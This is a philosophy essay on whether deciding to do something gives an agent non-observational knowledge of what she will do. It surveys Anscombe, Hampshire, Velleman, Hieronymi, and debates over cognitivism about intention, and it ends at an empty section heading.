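# Knowing What You Will Do by Deciding It: Decision, Prediction and Deliberate Action

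## What is it to know what you will do by deciding it?

People usually know what they are about to do. Someone who has decided to take the early train tomorrow can say tonight that she will be on it, normally without studying her own habits to work this out. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something on purpose, have argued since the 1950s about what sort of knowledge this is and whether it is really knowledge.

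The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the argument one of its standard examples in *Intention* (1957), the sentence "I am going to fail this exam." Two students might both say it, one who has not studied and one who knows the material well enough to pass but means to fail. If asked why, they will give different kinds of answer. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) works through a version in which one speaker answers that he has failed every other exam in the course, and the other that she wants to annoy her parents. His past failures are evidence that he will fail again, while her wish to annoy her parents is what makes failing worth doing to her.

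Yet the two students have the same view of the future. Both expect a failing mark, and both may already have put the resit in the calendar. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) compares a player who expects to lose a match with one who has decided to throw it, and describes them as reaching the same view of the future by two routes.

### Deciding, predicting and knowing

A decision settles the question whether to do something. It leaves the agent with an intention, the state of being settled on doing it, now or later. This state lasts beyond the moment of decision. If the second student decided on Sunday to fail, she still intends to fail on Monday, even while she is asleep or thinking about lunch. Soteriou observes in *Determining the Future* that someone who has decided to do something tomorrow makes her further plans on the assumption that she will do it.

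A prediction is a view about what will happen, held because of evidence that it is likely. One can predict the weather, a neighbour's behaviour, or one's own. Predicting one's own behaviour is self-prediction, and another person with the same evidence could reach the same conclusion. Anscombe uses "prediction" more broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as what she calls estimates of the future. In her terms, both students predict, but only the first makes an estimate. Later writers such as Hieronymi use the word in the narrower sense.

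The considerations that move the second student are practical reasons. They count for or against doing something, but may leave open whether anyone will do it. Deliberation is the weighing of such reasons before a decision. An action is deliberate when the agent means to do it and knows of it beforehand, whether or not she deliberated. Somebody who hears a knock and gets up to open the door usually hasn't weighed any reasons, but she knows as she crosses the room that she is going to open it. A patient who sees the doctor's hammer coming may also know that her leg will jerk, but the jerk isn't deliberate because she doesn't mean to do it.

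What an agent means to do, and so what she can know by deciding, depends on how one describes the action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally, though there was only one blow. Just before the blow, he knew that he was about to strike a stranger but not that he was about to strike his father.

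Knowledge takes more than true belief. If a student sees a black cat cross the road, concludes that he will fail, and does fail, his belief was true only by luck, so he didn't know he would fail. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires. Some say good reasons or evidence, others a reliable way of forming beliefs, and nearly all want to exclude this kind of luck. Feeling sure does not turn a true belief into knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes psychological certainty, which is how convinced a person is, from epistemic certainty, which depends on the person's position, such as the evidence she has. The student who means to fail may be fully convinced that she will, but we still need to ask what, if anything, puts her in a position to be certain.

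### The decision account

Practical knowledge is an agent's knowledge of what it is doing or will do, when that knowledge comes from its intention and not from observation. One can call the application of this idea to future action the decision account. It makes three claims about an agent who acts deliberately:

1. The agent knows what it will do before it does it.
2. It knows this because it has decided to do it.
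3. The knowledge does not rest on evidence about the agent.

The first claim is about knowledge, so events can show it to be false in a particular case. If the college cancels the exam, the student who meant to fail it did not know that she would. Anscombe allowed that someone who says what she is going to do may be lying about her intention, or may be sincere and still say something false because she never carries it out. On this account, people who decide what to do know what they will do when things go normally, but they are not infallible.

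The second claim requires that the knowledge come from making the decision, not just that it come later. Suppose the student decides on Sunday to fail, forgets, and on Monday finds the plan in her diary next to a long record of plans that she carried out. She may now be confident that she will fail, and her confidence is based partly on her decision, but she has learned of that decision from evidence, as someone else could. On the decision account, settling whether to fail ordinarily already involves reaching a view on whether she will.

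The third claim is compatible with the student relying on plenty of evidence, such as that the exam is on Tuesday or that an empty answer book earns a failing mark. Some of it is even about herself, because she cannot sensibly decide to do what she believes she is unable to do. Soteriou makes the general point that evidence about one's abilities and about future circumstances, such as when the tide will come in, limits what one can rationally decide. But this evidence does not establish which of her options the student will take, and the account denies that she picks out failing by asking which option is most likely.

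The third claim also doesn't imply that such evidence is lacking. A classmate who heard of the student's plan could predict the result from it, and so could she. Speaks notes that someone asked to justify "I am going to fail this exam" might reply "Because I always do what I want." That reply offers some evidence, but it supports the conclusion only if we assume that she intends to fail.

A philosopher can accept the first claim and reject the third. Paul Grice took a position close to this in 1971, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). On his view, we infer what we will do from the condition of our will and premises about our own abilities, so our decision still matters, but as a fact about ourselves from which we draw a conclusion. This is probably the closest rival explanation of the everyday fact about the early train. The choice between the two explanations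 depends largely on whether a belief can be knowledge if the believer lacked sufficient evidence for it beforehand.

### Where the account came from

*Intention* opens with three uses of its central notion: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action itself. Anscombe distinguished an expression of intention from an estimate of the future by the justification a speaker would give, as with the two students. She refused to rely on an intuitive grasp of the difference and thought introspection useless for the purpose. She also contributed the idea of knowledge without observation. A person usually knows whether her knee is bent without relying on a tingle in it. Anscombe argued that people can similarly say what they are doing without looking. She took the term "practical knowledge" from ancient and medieval philosophy and illustrated it with a man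 who directs a project without seeing it. In the same section, she raised the difficulty of saying what the man knew if nobody carried out his orders.

A year later, in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), Stuart Hampshire and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made deciding central. They compared "I know now what I will do" with sentences such as "I know which I like" and "I now know what I want." A person who says any of these things in the normal way is not appealing to evidence. Ogleznev (2011), in *Intentionality in Herbert Hart’s legal philosophy*, summarises their thesis as the claim that this kind of certainty about one's own voluntary actions is necessarily connected with deciding to do something, and also with intending to do it and doing it intentionally. That comes close to the second and third claims of the decision account. The comparison with liking gives only partial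 support, though, because a shopper's present state of mind settles which of two coats she likes, while what she will do tomorrow also depends on what happens tomorrow.

Hampshire's *Thought and Action* (1959) made the point part of a general theory of human agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the book alongside Anscombe's as an influential source for the idea that someone doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Hacker (2005), in a tribute to Hampshire, stresses how far-reaching the notion of intention is in that theory, in which perception and action are interwoven. He also finds gaps in the theory and tries to fill them in Hampshire's spirit. The article had started from a few sentences and their use, and the book broadened its scope by making knowledge of one's own actions part of an account of what an agent is.

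Richfield and Copi (1961), in *Deciding and Predicting*, brought the topic into the philosophy of science. Their short discussion note dealt with how deciding one's own action relates to predicting it, which they thought relevant to two disputes of the time, over the nature of analysis and over scientific explanation. Their footnotes suggest why. One cites the 1948 article in which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanations and predictions share a logical structure. If a person can say truly what she will do without deriving it from laws and evidence, her statement about the future does not fit that pattern. Most of the other footnotes cite a 1957 article by Paul Henle, "Do We Discover Our Uses of Words?" This is probably because a speaker who says how she would apply a word to a new case may be either predicting her usage or deciding on it, and a philosopher who analyses concepts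 by asking what people would say needs to know which.

Hieronymi takes the picture of two routes to one's future from Hampshire's *Freedom of the Individual* (1965). In a lecture of March 1965, published as *Freedom of Mind* (1967), Hampshire defended the related thesis that however much experimenters discover about the causes of a man's beliefs, he still has to settle by argument what to believe and what to aim at. In the exam example, a complete causal history of the second student's plan would not relieve her of deciding whether to go through with it. That is a good reason to think that evidence cannot replace the decision, but it is not yet a reason to think that the decision gives her knowledge.

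Other philosophers took up the subject in the 1960s, including Carl Ginet in 1962 and Richard Taylor in 1964. Soteriou says that much of this literature addressed a different question, whether someone who is deliberating about what to do can already know what they will decide.

### Doing now and doing later

Anscombe wrote mostly about present action. In *Anscombe II*, Holton counts only six of her book's fifty-two sections as being about the expression of intention for the future. When she returns to the topic in the last three, she holds that her account of intention in present action applies there too.

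Knowing what one will do requires more than knowing what one is doing, because it covers the finished action. If a car hits a pedestrian the moment she steps off the kerb, it is still true that she was crossing the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the openness of the progressive, meaning that "she is doing it" does not imply that she will get it done. But if she had said beforehand "I will cross the road," the accident would have made her wrong. Anything may happen between the decision and the finished action, including a change of mind. There is also less to observe when the action is in the future. Someone writing a book review can look at the page, but someone who intends to write one next month, and has yet to open the book, has no action under way to observe.

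The continuity between the two counts against this. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, suggests that an intention for the future becomes an intention in action when the time for acting comes. If that is right, the student who leaves her answer book blank on Tuesday is acting on the intention she formed on Sunday, and it would be odd if that intention could give her knowledge during the exam but not before it. Some philosophers accept this result, holding that practical knowledge extends only to what is already in progress. They may add that even an intention for the future is about something in progress. Defenders of the decision account cannot take this position, because their account concerns what one will do later. They have to maintain that the student already knew on Sunday evening that she would fail.

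## How does deciding differ from predicting?

A listener who doesn't know which of the two students said "I am going to fail this exam" can find out by asking "Why?" Philosophers have also tried to distinguish deciding from predicting by the sort of mistake each can involve, by how each relates to the truth, and by how people answer questions about their own future. All of these criteria fit the two students well, but less clear cases show what each criterion depends on.

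### Asking "Why?"

Speaks distinguishes three uses of the question "Why?" If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, the answer may be that the sign listed them, which is evidence. If she says that the lights went out, the answer may be that a fuse blew, which is a cause. If she says that a man suddenly left a lecture, the answer may be that he needed more coffee, which was his reason for leaving. Near the end of *Intention*, Anscombe holds that a statement about the future expresses an intention when "Why?" applies to it in this last sense.

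By this criterion, the same fact can be evidence for one person and a practical reason for another, depending on whether they take it to make an action likely or worthwhile. Marušić and Schwenkler point out in *Intending is Believing* that the difficulty of a test could lead one person to estimate that she will fail it and another to choose to fail it, perhaps to prove a point.

Even a prediction about oneself can be a practical reason. Hieronymi suggests that a player might throw a match because she predicts that she will lose anyway and wants to save her strength. Her opponent's superior play is evidence that she will lose, and her expectation of losing is then a reason to lose on purpose.

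Hieronymi therefore distinguishes deciding from predicting by the question the agent uses her reasons to answer. The player can ask whether she will lose, just as she can ask whether any other player will lose. She can also ask whether to lose. Her coach may advise her on that question, but only she can settle it, and when she does, she has an intention and not just an expectation.

People sometimes decide for no reason. A woman who says she is going to take the long way home may answer "No particular reason" when a friend asks why, and Anscombe accepts this as an answer to her question "Why?" People also make predictions on a hunch. Since neither speaker has a reason to offer, the test can't depend on the reasons people give. Marušić and Schwenkler say that it depends on which sense of "Why?" applies, whether or not the speaker has much of an answer. Different objections also apply to decisions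 and predictions. If the friend says the long way is muddy, she gives the woman a reason to change her plan. To cast doubt on a hunch that the woman will go that way, the friend would need to say something about what the woman is likely to do.

In the last section of *Intention*, Anscombe discusses a harder case, in which someone expresses both an intention not to do something and a belief that she will do it. A smoker on her way to a party might say that she isn't going to smoke there, and then admit that she will. Asked why, she would cite her doctor's advice for the first remark and her record at parties for the second. The test classifies both remarks correctly, but it doesn't settle whether she is entitled to make them together.

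### Mistakes of judgement and mistakes of performance

Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shops. Suppose both lists include "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective has made a mistake about what the man bought, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he corrects it by altering his list. The shopper can't correct his own mistake by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine", because his mistake was to pick up the wrong packet.

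A man says to himself "Now I press Button A" but presses Button B. Anscombe says that this mistake is "not one of judgment but of performance" (quoted in Teichman 2022, *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*). The students can make either kind of mistake. If the student who hasn't studied passes because the questions happen to suit him, he misjudged his chances but did nothing wrong in the exam. If the student who means to fail absent-mindedly ticks the right boxes, her mistake is in what she did.

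People also contradict a statement of intention differently from a prediction. Teichman discusses Anscombe's example of a man who is pumping poisoned water into a house. If he says "I'm poisoning the inhabitants," someone may answer "You won't, for I'm going to stop you." The person who answers accepts his description of what he is up to and sets out to prevent it, whereas someone who disagrees with a weather forecast can only offer a different one.

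An outcome can differ from a decision without any mistake of performance. A shopper who sees good tomatoes and drops his plan to buy peppers comes home with a basket that doesn't match his list, but he has made no mistake of performance or judgement. If his list includes something that no shop in town sells, he has made a mistake of judgement about the shops. The student who means to fail her exam makes the same kind of mistake if the college cancels it, because she wrongly believed that there would be an exam. A decision relies on ordinary beliefs about the world, and an error in any of them can prevent the agent from doing what she decided. Anscombe's contrast applies most clearly when those beliefs are true and the agent has not changed her mind.

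Teichman reads Anscombe as saying that the man still had practical knowledge that he was pressing Button A, and that only the execution needed correcting. Teichman accepts that such "knowledge" may sometimes be untrue. On the decision account, however, knowledge must be true. If the student ticks the right boxes by accident, she did not know that she would fail, even though the mistake was in her performance.

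Philosophers now call the contrast between the two lists a difference in "direction of fit". The phrase suggests that the two cases are symmetrical, with the detective fitting his list to the basket and the shopper fitting the basket to his list. Frost (2012), in a dissertation on Anscombe's two kinds of mistake, argues that direction of fit is a hopeless idea because practical and theoretical thought are not symmetrical. In the shop example, one asymmetry is that a shopper who finds an empty shelf may sensibly change his list to suit what he can buy, but a detective who changed the basket to suit his notes would be tampering with evidence.

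### Reflecting the truth and creating it

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, objects that talk of direction of fit conflates two distinctions. The first is between regarding something as true and regarding it as something to bring about, which is roughly the difference between believing and wanting. The second is between two ways of regarding a claim as true, or accepting it. A person can accept it so as to reflect the truth or so as to create the truth. Suppose two students accept that they will fail an exam, one because he hasn't studied and the other because he means to fail. The first student is trying to get right a fact that doesn't depend on his opinion, while the second is making it a fact.

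Velleman has to explain how accepting that you will do something can make you do it, since accepting that it will rain does not make it rain. He compares two ways of catching a glass. In the first, a child knocks the glass off a table, and an adult's hand shoots out before she has fully realised that it is falling. She learns that she has moved by observing it. In the second, an older child holds up the glass and calls "Here, catch!" This time the adult accepts that she will put out her hand, and this acceptance prompts the movement.

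According to Velleman, the link is an inclination to be in conscious control of what one does. It keeps the adult from acting on her other motives until she has accepted that she is going to act. Once she has, it reinforces those motives, because she stays in control by doing what she has accepted she will do. If she then puts out her hand, what she accepted is true, and Velleman calls it "directive" knowledge, in contrast with the "receptive" knowledge she gets by observing a reflex. He thinks it matters less whether we call her state a belief.

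Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to classify. A student who is convinced that he will fail may panic and fail as a result, so his conviction makes itself true, yet he never decided to fail. Velleman can answer that the student did not accept the claim in order to make it true, and that the panic was a side effect. This answer is harder to give for a patient who works at believing that she will recover because she thinks confidence helps. She wants her belief to make itself true, but she can't simply decide to recover.

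Velleman's account of the mechanism excludes the patient, because it works only for claims about one's own behaviour. Marušić and Schwenkler also deny that self-fulfilling beliefs are intentions, and their view of practical reasons helps explain why. Someone who intends to do something sees doing it as worthwhile, but the patient's reason for believing that she will recover is that *believing* it would be worthwhile. So we still need the distinction between kinds of reason to say which ways of creating the truth are decisions.

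### From "will I?" to "shall I?"

If an agent's answer to "Will I?" helps to make itself true, she can sensibly answer it by asking what would be worth doing. Marušić and Schwenkler describe Daniel, who has been invited to a wedding. A friend who would like to share a hotel room asks whether he will be there. Daniel could answer by working out how often he accepts such invitations, but normally he would think about whether he would enjoy the wedding, whether he has an obligation to attend, what the journey would cost, and whether he has other plans. He treats "Will I go?" as though it were "Shall I go?", looking through the question about himself to the question of what to do. Marušić and Schwenkler call this "transparency", a term they take from Richard Moran's 2001 work.

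This does not always work. Daniel can't find out whether he will sneeze during the vows by considering whether to, because sneezing isn't up to him. If he decided a month ago to go, he will probably just say yes, without thinking again about the cost of the train. And if he has accepted five invitations and pulled out every time, his friend would be wise to ask for more than his opinion of this wedding before she books the room. Marušić and Schwenkler claim only that transparency holds in the ordinary case, and they cite Moran's description of it as a kind of ideal, which leaves room for irresolute people.

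Even in the ordinary case, the practice can look irrational. The fact that the wedding will be fun does not show that Daniel will be there. He seems to need a further step, from "I have decided to go" to "I will go", and this step would be only as good as the evidence that he carries out his decisions. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that his intention to go is his belief that he will, so no further step is needed. They acknowledge that the two could instead be distinct and connected by an inference, or by a rational requirement to believe that one will do what one intends. Transparency alone can't settle which explanation is right, because Daniel would think about the cost and the company in the same way on any of them.

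### The chip and the lunchtime walk

Hieronymi illustrates the difference between deciding and predicting with an example adapted from one she heard from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A student volunteers for an experiment in which neuroscientists implant a chip in her brain that lets them control her thoughts and, through them, her behaviour. They promise not to make her do anything out of character and tell her they will send her for a walk around campus at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will go for a walk. She has answered "Will I?" without considering "Shall I?", and anyone else who trusted the neuroscientists could have reached the same answer.

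Predicting that she will walk doesn't make her walk. If the chip simply moved her legs, she could wait for that to happen, but she wouldn't be walking intentionally. The neuroscientists plan to get her to decide to walk, and she does not decide to walk by expecting that she will. When she does decide, it will be because of something she sees in favour of walking, such as the sunshine. If the chip had worked on a thousand earlier volunteers, she would have more reason to expect that she will decide to walk, but she would still have to make the decision.

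The example doesn't depend on whether a decision produced by a chip is really the student's own, because a similar gap between predicting and deciding appears without one. If a friend who knows her well told her that she would go for a walk at lunchtime, she might believe it and still have to decide whether to go.

### Does deciding require a separate standpoint?

Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant often say that a person in the student's position can view her future from two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, her walk is an event with causes, which she can predict as she would anyone else's. From the practical standpoint, it is something for her to choose.

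Korsgaard, in her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, bases a version of this view on the human capacity for reflection. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Once the student has done this, her desire for fresh air is no longer enough to make her go outside, and she has to decide whether to act on it. Korsgaard says that to the person deliberating, it is "as if there were something over and above all of your desires" which chooses among them, though to an observer it may look as if the strongest desire wins. She is describing what deliberation is like, and does not think it proves that there is a separate self. Her later paper *How We Can Be Free* (2024) restates the Kantian principle behind this view, that a rational agent must act "under the idea of freedom" and so cannot regard her will as determined by anything outside it.

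The view is attractive because it explains why the student's forecast can't replace her decision, and because it allows her to accept whatever scientists discover about the causes of her behaviour without giving up deliberation. Kantians can also treat forecasts as useful. Korsgaard argues, in a passage from her lectures that Philosophy News reposted, that if predictions can warn us when our self-control is about to fail, they are far more likely to increase it than to diminish it.

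Hieronymi agrees that no prediction amounts to a decision, but she thinks the two questions, with their different reasons, are enough to explain this. She objects to the metaphor of standpoints because philosophers have used it to support two further claims. One is that people can or must ignore predictions about themselves when they make decisions. But she points out that good decisions often take such predictions into account, as when someone allows for the chance that she will forget her password. The student with the chip might even decide to set off early because she believes the neuroscientists will make her walk anyway and she would rather not wait around. She would be using a prediction about her own behaviour as a practical reason, without having to switch standpoints.

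The other claim is that nobody can decide on something while regarding it, from the same standpoint, as certain. In a handout for the same argument, Hieronymi, in *Decision and Prediction*, sets out the case for this claim in steps, which come to the following:

1. Someone who is deciding whether to walk must entertain two possible futures, each of which she takes to depend on her decision.
2. So she must regard the future as open.
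3. She cannot, from one standpoint, regard it as both open and certain.
4. So if she is certain that she will walk, she must change her standpoint before she can decide whether to.

Hieronymi thinks that the first step requires too much. A person can settle whether twice two is four without seriously considering a world in which it isn't. Her main reply is that, for the walk to be "open", the student has to regard it as depending on her decision but needn't regard it as uncertain. Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that carries a 30 per cent chance of a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. The patient's future is uncertain, but she has no decision to make about whether the illness develops. The student sees her walk as certain and still dependent on her decision, because she is certain of the decision too.

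This reply removes the contradiction, though a Kantian could still doubt that anyone can be certain of a decision she has yet to make. Hieronymi grants that the question whether to walk is in some sense essentially first-personal, and a Kantian who means no more than that by "practical standpoint" has little to disagree with. They still differ over what the student may think while she is deciding. If she can't regard her will as determined from outside, she has to stop thinking about the chip, at least while she decides. Hieronymi thinks she can keep believing that the chip will work while she looks at the weather and decides.

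Both sides would object if the student sat back and waited for a decision to arrive. Hieronymi follows Jean-Paul Sartre in calling this bad faith, since she would be pretending that the prediction settles the matter without her. Marušić and Schwenkler apply the term more widely, holding that evidence about an action that is up to the agent is bound to be inconclusive, and that trying to settle what she will do by consulting it is bad faith. That seems too harsh on the student at eleven o'clock. She believes what the neuroscientists told her, but she isn't using it to avoid a decision. Her belief may even be knowledge, but it isn't practical knowledge, because it comes from their word and not from her own intention.

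## If you decide to do something, do you believe that you will?

Most philosophers hold that a person can't know something without believing it. If they are right, the student who decided on Sunday to fail her exam can't have known that she would fail unless she believed it. So the decision account requires that decisions bring beliefs about the future. Decisions seem to do this in easy cases. Someone who has decided to take the early train would normally say, if asked, that she will be on it. But people also decide to do things they doubt they will manage or may well forget to do, and some philosophers conclude that a decision needn't bring any such belief.

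### Three views of intention

Cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler defend a strong version, on which an intention simply is a belief. In their view, two students can both believe that they will fail, but one student's belief is an intention because she bases it on what she thinks makes failing worthwhile. Velleman's early version, from 1989, defines an intention as an expectation that makes itself true and that the agent holds because she wants it to come true. The content of the expectation includes both of these facts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* uses the example of an insomniac to explain why the definition mentions a desire. He believes that he won't go to sleep, and worrying about it may keep him awake, but he doesn't intend to lie awake.

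According to Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, intending to do something requires believing that you will do it, but the intention isn't itself a belief. He compares an intention to a planet, which must orbit a star to count as a planet but doesn't include the star. On his view, someone who intends to fail an exam must believe that she will, but that belief isn't part of her intention, which is a practical state, more like a desire.

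The American philosophers of action Donald Davidson, Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul deny that intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. Bratman identifies intentions by their role in planning. A person who intends to do something tends not to reopen the question, and she works out the steps she will need to take. Her intentions should be consistent with her beliefs, but she may have no opinion on whether she will succeed.

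The decision account could work with either of the first two views, because it needs only the step from deciding to believing. But cognitivism isn't enough to establish it. Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, identifies intentions with beliefs that people form from evidence alone. Over a lifetime, a person learns which outcomes she pursues for their own sake. She predicts that she will pursue them again and infers which of her actions are most likely to cause them. On this view, deciding is a kind of predicting, so she believes that she will do what she intends, but her knowledge rests on evidence about herself, contrary to the decision account's third claim.

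### Saying it and planning on it

Marušić and Schwenkler offer three arguments, each presenting their view as the best explanation of something familiar. One, the argument from transparency, is that if Daniel's intention to go to the wedding is his belief that he will, he doesn't need to infer one from the other. Paul thinks that Daniel does make an inference, and if Daniel's decisions nearly always lead to action, he may make it without noticing. In *Why Cognitivism?*, Levy (2018) finds the standard case for cognitivism unconvincing. He replies to the other two arguments and to a further one about practical knowledge, but he doesn't discuss transparency.

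The argument from expression begins with the fact that people usually express an intention by saying what they will do. "I'm going to Peter's party" can express an intention to go, and the same words can express a belief. Since assertions generally express beliefs, Marušić and Schwenkler conclude that the intention and the belief are one state.

Grice had noticed in 1971 that it is also strange to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." In an imaginary conversation that Levy reproduces, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday but may not be there. His friend is baffled. The man explains that the police are going to ask him awkward questions that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend replies that he should have said at the start that he intended to go if he was not in prison. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* cites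 a similar observation by Gilbert Harman. If a man says that he needn't save for his old age because he is planning to win the lottery, we take it as a joke, since he can't think he will win.

Cognitivists can explain why the concert-goer baffles his friend. If intending to go includes believing that one will, he has taken back part of what he first conveyed. But Marušić and Schwenkler also hold that people usually say "I intend to go", like "I believe it's raining", when they aren't quite sure, and that someone whose mind is made up says "I'll go." If so, "I intend to, but I might not" should often sound natural, and it does once the listener knows what the doubt is about. The oddity of Grice's example is therefore weaker evidence for cognitivism than it first appears.

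Levy has two replies to the argument from expression. He points out that people use plain statements to express many states besides belief. An unprepared student who tells himself "I'm going to pass" may only be expressing a hope. Someone who says "I have a splitting headache" may be expressing her pain, much as a groan would, and "I'm going to the party" might express an intention in the same way.

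Levy's other reply grants that the speaker is making an assertion, but holds that asserting anything leads listeners to expect that the speaker believes it, whatever her state of mind. He tests this with a sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous, "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." This is as absurd to think as it is to say. "I'm going to stop at the bookshop, but I don't believe I will" also sounds absurd. Yet a person might decide to stop there and, knowing how forgetful she is, form no belief that she will, and her state of mind is much less clearly absurd. If only saying it is absurd, conventions of speech can explain why. This reply depends on the example of the forgetful person, which cognitivists dispute.

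The third argument is about planning. Petra intends to visit Paris in February, so she makes plans to see friends there and books a bicycle tour to Versailles. This makes sense if she believes that she will be in Paris, but is puzzling if she regards it as an open question. Even a strong desire to be in Paris wouldn't commit her to any of these plans. Levy answers that her friends can plan around her visit because she has told them about it, and that Petra herself can make at least tentative plans if she thinks she has a reasonable chance of being there. Marušić and Schwenkler themselves say that if Petra fears an airline strike, she won't book a hotel room that she can't cancel. So Petra does seem to believe that she will go when her plans are firm, but this doesn't show that she lacks the intention to go when they are tentative.

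They also argue that Bratman is closer to cognitivism than he admits. Nobody is irrational for imagining rain while believing that it is sunny, because what we imagine doesn't have to be true. If intentions must be consistent with beliefs, they reason, intentions must also be subject to a standard of truth. But Levy lists weaker requirements that might explain the connection, such as that a person must not believe she *won't* do what she intends. Someone with no opinion about her chances would meet that requirement.

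### Believing without intending

If some beliefs about one's own future are intentions, cognitivists need to explain why others aren't. Bratman pressed this point against Velleman, who holds that people are inclined to do what they expect themselves to do. Suppose a woman sees an awkward step and believes she will trip over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bratman's objection that, on Velleman's theory, this belief should motivate her to trip as strongly as an intention would. But expecting to trip gives her no intention or inclination to do so. Velleman's definition of intention does exclude her belief, because she doesn't hold it out of a desire to trip. But the inclination that he thinks makes intentions motivating should respond to any expectation about what one will do, including hers. He could answer that this inclination only reinforces motives a person already has,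 and that she has no motive for tripping. But then her other motives explain more of what she does, which leaves less for the expectation to explain.

Marušić and Schwenkler avoid the objection because they don't say that all expectations motivate. The woman's belief that she will trip is based on evidence about the step and her feet, so on their view it is a prediction. They treat side effects similarly. Petra believes that she will contribute to global warming by flying to Paris, but she doesn't intend to, because she sees the flight as a means to something she wants and the pollution as a mere result of the flight.

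Paul's example of Anna, based on Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, is harder for them. Anna considers what her love affair is doing to her reputation and her children, and decides to end it. But she is so attached to her lover that she will never try. Clark argues that Anna believes she will leave him, since she will have been wrong if she doesn't, but that she never intended to. If so, even a belief that rests on practical reasons is not always an intention.

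Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, replies that the belief of someone like Anna is as weak as her intention. If she buys expensive tickets for a trip with her lover when the time comes to end the affair, and she has no new evidence about herself and no new reason to continue it, then she probably never firmly believed that she would end it. Clark answers that Anna shows no sign of doubt before then. He thinks that her friends would marvel at what she is able to believe.

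Besides the belief, Clark requires that a person who intends to do something really be going to do it, in the sense in which someone was going to buy milk but forgot. Schwenkler objects to this too. He describes someone who decides to drive to the beach, not knowing that the only bridge has long been closed. She certainly intends to go, but anyone who knows about the bridge would deny that she is going, and would say only that she thinks she is.

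This dispute matters less to the decision account than to a theory of intention. Clark and Schwenkler agree that deciding brings some belief with it but disagree about whether that belief is enough for intending. Anna won't leave her lover, so on either description she doesn't know that she will.

### Intending without believing

The decision account is in more danger from people who intend to do something and don't believe that they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects three examples:

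- Davidson's copier is writing on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, trying to make ten copies at once. He doesn't know whether the impression is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without believing that he is.
- A patient described by Kieran Setiya is recovering from paralysis and isn't sure that he can clench his fist. He tries to clench it behind his back, under an anaesthetic, so that he can neither see nor feel it. The hand closes, as he intended, but he may not believe that it has.
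- A forgetful man intends to post his bills on the way to work. He knows what he is like and doesn't believe that he will do it. This is a variant of a case of Bratman's, in which a cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop but may ride home on "automatic pilot".

The copier and the patient are already acting, but we can adapt both examples to the future. A minute before he starts writing, the copier intends to make ten copies but doubts that he will.

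Harman and Velleman reply that such people intend only to try. On their view, the patient intends to try to clench his fist, and he believes that he will try. But if trying were all he intended, he would have done everything he intended even if his hand had stayed open. The reply is even less plausible for the man with the bills, because posting a letter is too easy for us to say that he intends merely to try. And if he forgets the bills, he won't try to post them either, so he has the same doubt about trying as about succeeding.

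Other cognitivists appeal to degrees of confidence. Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise be, even if she remains unsure. This fits all three examples, but it weakens the view considerably. If deciding to post the bills raises the man's confidence that he will post them from 10 to 40 per cent, he still doesn't believe that he will, so he doesn't know it.

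Marušić and Schwenkler prefer to say that partial intentions go with partial beliefs. Some intentions are partial because the agent hasn't fully made up her mind, as when Annie intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix. Others are partial because they contain unstated conditions. Following Luca Ferrero, they write the full content of an intention in this form:

to [PRE P₁, P₂, …] (act IF C₁, C₂, …)

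The Ps are preconditions, without which the agent can't carry out the intention, and the Cs are conditions without which she would choose not to. The forgetful man might intend to [PRE I remember] (post the bills IF nobody has paid them already). He believes that he will post the bills if he remembers and nobody has paid them. His intention has the same conditions, so he does believe what he intends.

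This preserves the match between intention and belief, but it doesn't give the man the belief that the decision account needs. He can be certain that he will post the bills if he remembers, and still think he will probably forget. At most he knows that conditional, and his wife, who wants to know whether the bills will be paid, would learn little from it.

Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, argues that Marušić and Schwenkler's defence is simple and elegant but fails to account for various aspects of intention and of how people express it. He argues that it also faces a dilemma and a counterexample, which undermine its claim to be the best explanation. That claim is the right target because, as Schwenkler acknowledges, even if all three arguments are good as they stand, we could have sufficient reason on other grounds to explain the same facts differently.

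Clark deals with the forgetful person differently. In his view, the cyclist has two answers to the question whether he will stop at the bookshop. He answers "yes" when he is settling the matter, but "I don't know" when he is estimating what will happen. Clark counts the first answer as a belief because the cyclist will turn out to have been wrong if he rides straight home. This is a generous definition of belief, and Clark accepts that it also covers hunches. Even if we adopt it, a person who sincerely says "I don't know" when he considers the evidence is unlikely to count as knowing what he will do.

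Some followers of Anscombe question the examples. They say that the copier does know that he is making ten copies, even if he has to press harder and start again, because one can be doing something without ever finishing it. Perhaps the patient also knows that he is in the course of clenching his fist. But the man who intends to post his bills tomorrow has not started posting them, unless we say that merely intending to do something already counts as being on the way to doing it.

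### What the decision account needs

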